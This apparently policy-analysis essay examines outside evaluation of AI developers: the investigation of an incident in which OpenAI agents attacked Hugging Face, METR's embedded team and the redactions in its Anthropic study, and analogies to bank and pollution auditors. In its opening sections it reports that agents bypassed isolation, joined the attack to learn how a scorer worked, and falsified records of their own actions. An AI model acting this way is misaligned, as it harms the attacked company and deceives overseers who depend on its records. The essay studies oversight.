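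| 15 and 16 August | An overlapping set of 1,196, for a total of about 1,300 | 400 million tokens a minute |

The transcripts included the agents' full reasoning. OpenAI also supplied the contents of the agents' main message board, and the investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data.

The investigators also could not query the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a sensible way to treat a model that has just attacked another company, but it meant that the investigators, who could read an agent's reasoning, could not change one instruction and run the model again to see whether it behaved differently.

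The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Many looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries.

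OpenAI wrote its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not try to confirm. Their work was still the only external investigation of the incident, according to Goyal and colleagues.

### The embedding pledges

An evaluator who works permanently inside a company does not depend on being invited back. On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would follow. Later that month, the White House Accord encouraged companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

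In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, and on 15 October it announced a team from METR. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "close the gap" between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. METR's six researchers have nearly the same access as employees, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

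The exclusion of architecture could matter because evaluators rely heavily on reading a model's reasoning, and some researchers fear that developers will adopt designs in which models reason in a form that people can't read. METR's team would notice if the readable text disappeared. But if Anthropic were only considering such a design, the exclusion might prevent the team from seeing the details.

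METR's publications on Anthropic since the announcement do not show what the embedded team can achieve. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) started their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* before the new arrangement and relied solely on the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could still have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat that METR's November assessment of the company's research was also separate from the embedded team's work.

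### The comparison with bank examiners

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners in the largest banks to catch risks before they affect the public. The comparison fits the daily routine, since bank examiners and METR's team both have an office in the building, read internal records and can question the person who did the work.

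METR's team at Anthropic has less authority than bank examiners. US law lets federal examiners inspect all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and regulators can order it to end an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. If the team discovered a serious danger, it could warn the company and publish, but it could not order anyone to stop training a model.

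Bank examiners' reports are confidential, and the bank itself generally may not release them. Examiners don't need publicity because they have other ways to make a bank act. METR has only persuasion and publicity, so a redaction that hides a problem at Anthropic deprives readers of evidence and METR of much of its influence.

Legal powers do not guarantee good supervision. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open. The examiners had found many of the bank's problems, but their superiors had been slow to force it to fix them. If METR found a problem at Anthropic, no superior would have the power to force the company to fix it. The European Commission's powers under Article 92 of the AI Act are closer to a bank regulator's, but they provide for evaluations of particular models, not for resident staff.

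### More material than people can read

Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days have 216 hours in total, enough to read about 4.3 million tokens, or at most a couple of such transcripts out of about 1,300.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. This was also too much to check properly. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were partly relying on a model they were investigating. They did not catch it lying in its analysis, but were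 not confident that they would have noticed if it had. An evaluator in this position could ask to run another developer's open-weight model on the company's own machines and compare the results.

METR's team at Anthropic has more time, but also far more to cover. Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. He said that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the same arrangement as the best news of the week. Both men were commenting from outside, and their companies sell security services.

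Krell is right that six people can't review everything at Anthropic, but they may not need to. They can choose a narrow question and answer it well, as long as they tell readers what they left unexamined. Adding people will be difficult because METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), and more than a tenth of them are already on its team at Anthropic.

### Evidence that the company selects

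A company can mislead an assessor without deliberately hiding anything. OpenAI selected the original 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way is useful for reconstructing the attack, but it tends to over-represent the agents that took part. Investigators with only that set could not have worked out how many agents used the message board without joining the attack. For the final set, OpenAI searched for any agents that had used the board, which gave a much better picture of the whole group.

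The investigators also tested whether the final set was complete. They drew 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

Other assessors can use the same check whenever two records cover the same events. If a share *m* of the messages came from agents missing from the transcripts, the chance that a random sample of *n* messages contains none of them is

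(1 − m)ⁿ

If 3% of messages were untraceable, the probability that a random sample of 100 would contain none of them is 0.97^100, or about 0.048. An assessor who draws 100 messages at random and can trace every one can conclude, with about 95% confidence, that less than 3% are untraceable.

OpenAI supplied both records, so the check would not have exposed a company that removed the same agents from each. Removing agents would be harder than leaving out some transcripts, because agents reply to one another and a missing agent would leave gaps in other agents' conversations. The check also can't help an assessor who doesn't know that a second record exists. Employee-level access should be most useful here, because METR's team at Anthropic can look for records itself and hear about others from staff.

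### Sympathy with the company

People who share an office with those they assess may come to see problems as the company does. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He reported that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. One remedy is to move examiners to a different bank every few years, but a small nonprofit that audits AI companies has few staff to rotate in this way.

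METR has acknowledged a related pressure to preserve its working relationships. Partly for this reason, in the *Frontier Risk Report* it was slow to object to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but METR mentions no similar rule for weak claims that flatter a company. If it applied the rule only to criticism, the report as a whole would make the companies look better than the evidence supports.

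Sympathy is harder for readers to allow for than a choice METR discloses, because the people it affects may not notice it. The Hugging Face investigators saw something similar in their AI agents. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators worried that this had made their own impressions too charitable.

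As a precaution, the team can have a colleague who has never worked at the company read the draft and ask what the team would have written about a company it disliked. Goyal and colleagues suggest that many outside auditors could work alongside the few embedded ones, because outsiders are more independent, though they have less access.

### Staff who are afraid to talk

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

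Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express reprints in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property and denied having shared any. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

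OpenAI maintains that all three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They also said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

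People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, which quotes that report, notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the researchers about the additional breach. METR declined to comment to NPR.

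Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and Korbak says he received nothing in writing. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee could have broken a rule that managers would have overlooked in someone less critical of the company, or could have sincerely believed that the job required sharing something the company considered secret. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far that has not happened, and METR was among the four organisations in the November pilot.

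Whoever is right, anyone at OpenAI who talks to an evaluator now knows that two former colleagues say they lost their jobs over such conversations. The three employees also reported that others had become afraid. Their account is second-hand and they are in a dispute with the company, but frightened employees are unlikely to say so publicly.

Measures to protect secrets could make the problem worse. Reuters reported in October that one proposal under discussion would have company employees observe embedded teams as they work. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying a training method, but an engineer who wanted to tell the evaluator about a skipped test would probably wait until the observer had left, or say nothing.

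In the summer investigation, the investigators described many of the researchers they dealt with at OpenAI as forthcoming and collaborative. If METR reports how many people it asks to interview in its new assessment of OpenAI, how many decline, and whether anyone else is present at the interviews, readers can roughly judge whether that has changed.

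## Publishing findings when evidence is withheld

A developer that gives an evaluator access can still limit what the public learns by suppressing a finding or removing the evidence for it. A small calculation shows how much harm suppression can do. All its numbers are assumptions, since nobody knows how often audits miss serious flaws or how often developers suppress findings about them.

### A clean report on a flawed system

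Suppose an audit detects a serious flaw with probability d. With probability s, the developer then suppresses the finding, and the published report describes the system as clean. The public learns of the flaw only if the auditor finds it and the developer doesn't suppress it, which has a probability of d(1 − s). A flawed system therefore gets a clean report with probability

1 − d(1 − s)

An auditor with deep access might detect 80% of serious flaws, under a contract that lets the developer suppress half of those findings. If the developer does so, 60% of serious flaws stay unpublished. Outside testers might detect only 40% but publish everything they find, which also leaves 60% unpublished.

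Suppose that 30 out of 100 systems have a serious flaw and that neither method produces false alarms. Under either method, the 70 sound systems and 18 of the flawed ones get clean reports, so a system with a clean report has an 18 in 88 chance of being flawed, or about 20%. Deep access without suppression would miss 6 of the 30 flawed systems, which would lower that chance to 6 in 76, or about 8%.

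The formula leaves out one advantage of deep access. The developer learns about 24 flaws instead of 12 and can fix them even if it keeps half of them secret, although readers cannot tell whether it fixed them.

The result changes if suppressed reports go unpublished instead of being published as clean. Of the 24 flaws the auditor finds, 12 become public and 12 lead to no report. The only flawed systems with clean reports are the 6 that the auditor misjudged, so a system with a clean report again has an 8% chance of being flawed. A missing report would then prove a flaw to readers who knew that the audit had taken place.

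Most readers would not know that an unpublished audit had taken place. Suppose 30% of systems are flawed, and developers commission audits for one system in five without announcing them. Among 500 systems, 400 have had no audit, and 120 of those are flawed. Another 12 flawed systems have had an audit whose report was never published. If a reader sees no report on a system, the chance that it is flawed is 132 in 412, or 32%, barely more than the 30% for all systems. Announcing an audit when it begins makes a missing report much more informative. A missing report would still not prove that the system is flawed, because evaluators also abandon work for innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff.

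### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

A developer can also allow an auditor to publish its conclusion but remove the evidence for it. Readers then cannot judge how good the audit was, which is the d in the formula. This happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

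According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. The study took roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with fewer than four for the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI. Anthropic also supplied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

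The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. As Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

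The estimate also depends on the earlier rate. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the real earlier rate was 13.6, the ratio would be only 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

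METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and not all of its members agreed with the judgement. They had reason to be sceptical at first. METR explains at the start of the assessment (translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. Most of the team accepted the judgement anyway, which suggests that the internal evidence was persuasive, but readers can't see that evidence.

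### What outsiders can check

Anyone can benchmark Anthropic's released models and look for a change in the trend, but this would not settle the question. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Data from unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), these data are also why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5.

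The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models under the codenames METR received: Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to them, so it had to work with the scores Anthropic gave it, along with some sample tasks and answers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's analysis of measurements that METR itself had to take on trust. A few days of API access to one model would have let METR repeat some of the benchmarks and rely less on Anthropic.

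| METR's finding | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Scores of released models; how the estimate varies with METR's assumptions | Scores of unreleased models |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Very little | METR's reading of Anthropic's compute records |
| AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% | The general arguments METR gives | METR's judgement, which draws on redacted evidence |
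| METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months | Whether progress slows during that time | The analysis of bottlenecks, most of which is redacted |
| METR has described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions | Its table of evidence it could and could not discuss | That the table is complete |

Readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment for the 80% figure. METR calls it a guess with substantial uncertainty and believes that other causes played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while others described trying many more ideas because AI had made experiments quicker to set up. Anthropic's staff did not agree, so readers who know only METR's estimate of about 80% cannot tell how a different team would have weighed the same records.

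Redaction can also make weak evidence look more important than it is. METR published the results of informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, a training run takes just as long however quickly someone sets it up. The Indian Express nevertheless included the figure among its key takeaways. Journalists could not report many of the better measurements because they had been redacted, while the dramatic poll figure was still in the text.

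### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study. Its redaction right under METR's embedded arrangement is narrower and did not apply here, so the study does not show how Anthropic will use that right.

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the commercial and safety grounds described earlier. In the reply that ETV Bharat reprints, he called the decision a trade-off that he thought was right, though Anthropic was still weighing it.

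His argument is stronger for some of the redacted material than for the rest. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Knowing which algorithmic improvements had worked could save a competitor months of research. A forecast of the next model's benchmark score would not tell a competitor how to build it, although it could reveal when a rival product was likely to arrive. The commercial reason therefore seems to be the main one for redacting the forecasts.

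McCandlish also wrote that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his own. He has seen the redacted evidence, so his agreement lends those conclusions some support. It would be more convincing if it went against the company's interest, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast.

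He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. METR is one of the few outsiders that could compare such an analysis with the internal data. An evaluation agreement should let the evaluator comment publicly when a developer later makes claims about evidence the evaluator has seen, even if the evaluator cannot reveal that evidence.

### Four tests for a redaction

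METR had more experience reviewing redactions than having its own work redacted. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low, and since 2025 it has shown METR the private versions.

| METR's review | Subject | What the public did not get | METR's main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Technical details of training, data filtering and differences between models | Risk low, but some of the reasoning may be overconfident |
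| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February risk report | A separate document with monitoring results and survey details | Report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | A central estimate of just under a twofold acceleration | Risk low, but models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |

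"Sabotage" here means actions, such as secretly weakening safety research, that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed another part of the August report.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the report both with and without redactions and asked METR to comment on them publicly. METR applied four criteria:

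- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing information mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

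The 2025 redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. METR accepted the company's reasons, which were the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, but objected to one redaction. Part of the argument was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and Anthropic had removed the information supporting this. METR recommended a summary, and the final version included a statement that METR had received an estimate of how much more *effective compute* Anthropic had used, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The final version did not include the figure, and METR could not verify it directly, so readers had no confirmation that the estimate was correct.

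METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, applied the same criteria and raised more specific objections. Anthropic had justified four of its five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. The fifth, labelled as a matter of public safety, also concerned the company's own security. METR thought that part of one redacted passage could have been published with little downside. Overall, it judged that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding.

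Wrong labels matter because a reader who can't see a passage has to rely on its label. "Public safety" sounds like a better reason to withhold something than "commercially sensitive", so a company has an incentive to choose it.

METR's materiality test, as worded, covers only METR's disagreements with the company. It should also cover agreements that depend on redacted evidence, because readers most need to be careful with favourable verdicts when they can't see the evidence. METR went beyond its own test in 2025, when it disclosed that it accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.1 on the basis of redacted information.

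The November 2026 study of Anthropic's research would do badly on the same four criteria. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, and the missing material mattered a great deal to the conclusions. The opening notice gives one general reason for all the redactions. METR recorded that reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal. The difference from March probably has more to do with the subject than with a change in Anthropic's attitude. Anthropic could reveal little about how it trains models and still argue that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage anything, but a study of why research is speeding up is about those training methods.

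### Gaps that no redaction marks

A developer can omit a fact from its report entirely, which leaves nothing to redact. In March 2026, METR noted that Anthropic had told it various things in private correspondence that were not in the risk report, and that METR had not reviewed whether they should have been included. One concerned an automatic scan for training tasks that might reward the model for seeking power. Readers learned from METR's review that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. A basic check by people suggested that these were no more worrying than the others.

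For the May review, Anthropic gave METR a separate document containing some of the evidence behind its claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the document's contents, including an internal review, results of the company's monitoring for signs that research was accelerating, and details of how the company had followed up a staff survey. Readers can't tell from the redactions in a risk report how much evidence like this was left out of it.

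A report can mislead even when all the facts are public. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed to the original answers in the system card, a technical document Anthropic published with the model. Three employees had said such a replacement was likely and two had thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers when someone followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but could not tell how much without a fuller description.

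The clearest difference between public and private wording is in the August 2026 risk report, discussed earlier. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's choice is hard to defend on the test of balance, because "roughly" would not have given competitors any method to copy. An evaluator who sees both versions should therefore look at what the company removed and also compare the impressions the two versions leave. The evaluator could, for example, ask a colleague who has seen neither version to read the public one and estimate the figure. If the estimate is far from the private figure, the public wording is misleading.

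Private review can improve a public report even when the evidence stays confidential. In 2025, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, since that could teach it to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not publish the checklist answers. It had also wanted to test them by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published.

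METR's practice on revisions has since improved. In 2025, it disclosed that an earlier version of its review had contained 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with 3 and 9 in the published version. In March 2026, METR published reviews of both the February draft of the risk report and the March revision, listed the issues it had dropped, and recommended the earlier review. Readers could therefore see what Anthropic had originally claimed and how outside criticism had changed it.

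Anthropic had a general right to veto the March review, and its publication check led METR to rephrase one minor issue. But Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if a veto had stopped the report from appearing.

### Audit cards

A reader who can't see the evidence can at least learn how the evaluator obtained it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators report this context on a standard card with six headings. They found that most evaluation reports left out important facts, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access to the model. METR disclosed enough about its November study to fill in most of the card.

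| Heading | Entry for METR's November 2026 study |
|---|---|
| Who the auditor is | METR, unpaid but with free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it; a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work |
| Scope | Speed of progress, the part AI plays in it, and bottlenecks. Interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics |
| Methods | Trends in benchmark scores, company records, interviews and polls, with estimates under several assumptions |
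| Access | Most of the data METR requested, but no use of unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive |
| Integrity of the process | METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Two Anthropic researchers collected data, did analysis and gave feedback |
| Review | Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

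A card's entry on scope should also list every question the evaluator dropped, when, and at whose request. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part midway. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to suppress. Still, a developer could stop an inquiry the same way as soon as it began to look awkward.

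A card also has limited value if the developer can redact it. Anthropic removed METR's detailed description of the data METR had seen, and readers got a summary instead. Readers need the card most when much of the report is missing, so the contract should exempt it from redaction, except for entries that could reveal a secret, such as one naming a measurement that only one company makes.

Cards would be even more useful if evaluators gave each important conclusion twice, once based on the published evidence alone and once on everything they had seen. If METR estimated the acceleration at 1.5 from public evidence and 2 from all of it (both figures are invented), readers would know how much the estimate depended on withheld evidence. The second estimate appears in the report anyway, so adding the first would reveal little. Evaluators might find it hard to ignore what they know, so a colleague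 without access could make the public estimate instead.

This kind of disclosure depends on evaluators' willingness to complain. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access. A standard card helps because filling in a required entry looks less hostile than volunteering a criticism.

### A second reader and a later release

Someone other than the evaluator could read the full text and tell the public whether the published version represents it fairly. If this reader exposed four out of five suppressed findings in the opening calculation, the chance of suppression would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report from a deep-access audit would fall from 20% to about 11%. That chance could not fall below 8%, because the second reader cannot expose flaws that the auditor missed.

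Reading METR's 100 pages would take a few days, compared with the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic. A more demanding review would give a second team the underlying data without METR's conclusions and ask it for its own estimate. METR says both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the evidence together, so two competent teams could reach quite different answers. Publishing both estimates would show how much the result depends on who interprets the data.

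It is difficult to choose who should read the full report. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see it and subpoena Anthropic if necessary. A subpoena does not depend on the company's goodwill, but politicians may leak the contents and would need expert help to understand them. Another evaluator would have the expertise, although Anthropic might object to an organisation that also works for its competitors. Whoever reads the report needs the right to say publicly that a redaction misleads, because otherwise their review adds nothing to the report's credibility.

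The developer could also release the redacted evidence later. An algorithmic improvement loses its commercial value once competitors have found it or something better. If research is moving twice as fast as before, that may happen in about half the time. Anthropic could agree to reconsider each redaction after a year and publish whatever no longer gives competitors an advantage. METR could publish a digital fingerprint of its full report now, so that anyone could later confirm the text hadn't changed.

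Evidence from October 2026 would then arrive too late for decisions about the models of that time, but it would let outsiders judge how well METR had interpreted what it saw. Outsiders can start judging sooner if evaluators publish predictions based on the secret evidence. METR did not publish forecasts for future models. Its finding on bottlenecks comes closest, though METR says it is not confident in that finding. If progress on benchmarks fell back to the old rate by the autumn of 2027, that would count against METR's reading of the redacted evidence. The test would be imperfect, because Anthropic's models are already close to the maximum score on many of these benchmarks. A forecast for harder tasks, published with a probability and a date, would be easier to check.

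## Who chooses and pays the assessor

A developer can influence a report without removing a word from it, because the developer usually decides whom to hire, supplies the money or computing credits, and decides whether to invite the assessor back.

A developer's choice of assessor can bias the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose five evaluators, each using their own test, would find that a developer's monitoring system misses 18%, 24%, 30%, 36% and 42% of unauthorised actions. The average is 30%, but if the developer knows the evaluators' methods, it can hire the one with the easiest test. The public will then read 18%, even though that evaluator published freely and believes the figure.

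The hope of more work can also affect what an evaluator writes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC the worry of an auditor with an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Without falsifying anything, such an auditor can choose the milder of two defensible wordings or skip a test that would annoy the client. METR takes no fee but felt a similar pressure over redactions, because it needs access as much as other evaluators need money.

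Dependent evaluators also accept worse terms. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release and ended up with four. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

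### The Gujarat experiment

To measure the effect of this dependence, researchers need to change who hires and pays some auditors but not others. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Highly polluting factories there had to submit an audit every year, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. The regulator certified the auditors and could decertify them for false reports. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

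The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
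4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty between the two groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
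|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that re-checks placed just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention. In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the re-checks found that 59% did.

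In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants in the reformed system, so better auditors do not explain the difference between the systems.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants account for part of this gap, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a small violation, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

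The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is impossible to tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Paying auditors for accuracy probably had its own effect, because the pollution levels they reported jumped when it began, but something else could have changed at the same time.

### What would carry over to AI

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license organisations to verify AI companies' safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs it, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Gujarat's auditors were already licensed under its old system, and most of that system's incentives would remain if developers could choose and pay whichever licensed organisation they liked.

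Re-checks would carry over well to AI tests with a definite result, such as how often a model completes a hacking task. If a second team repeated one test in five, chosen at random, an evaluator who had falsified ten results would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one re-checked. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available.

Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be much harder. No measurement can establish, for example, whether METR was right that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Paying evaluators to agree with a second opinion would reward them for giving the answer they expected others to give.

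Random assignment worked in Gujarat because there were hundreds of plants and dozens of firms that could do the same job. AI has only a few leading developers, and Freedman told NPR there are a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. A random draw could send biologists to assess a company's computer security. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields, where an auditor needs time to learn about the client.

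The size of the effect may not carry over either. Gujarat's auditors competed on price and often made up their readings, and nobody has shown anything comparable among AI evaluators. Factories cut pollution because they feared the regulator, and a developer that expects no penalty has less reason to respond to an honest report.

### Publication rights in clinical trials

Drug companies often pay academics to test their products, under contracts that cover publication. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) compared what such contracts allowed with what readers learned. It examined the protocols, or study plans, of 647 trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003.

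Of these protocols, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and in 393 of those the company could block or at least review what the academics wrote. The wording was often too ambiguous to tell which, so the share of companies that could block publication is unknown. An earlier study of 88 Danish protocols, which Kasenda and colleagues cite, found that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials.

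Readers seldom learned about these rights. For 197 of the 268 published trials whose agreements the researchers could see, the paper did not mention the agreement. In another comparison, 25 papers suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of them contained restrictions.

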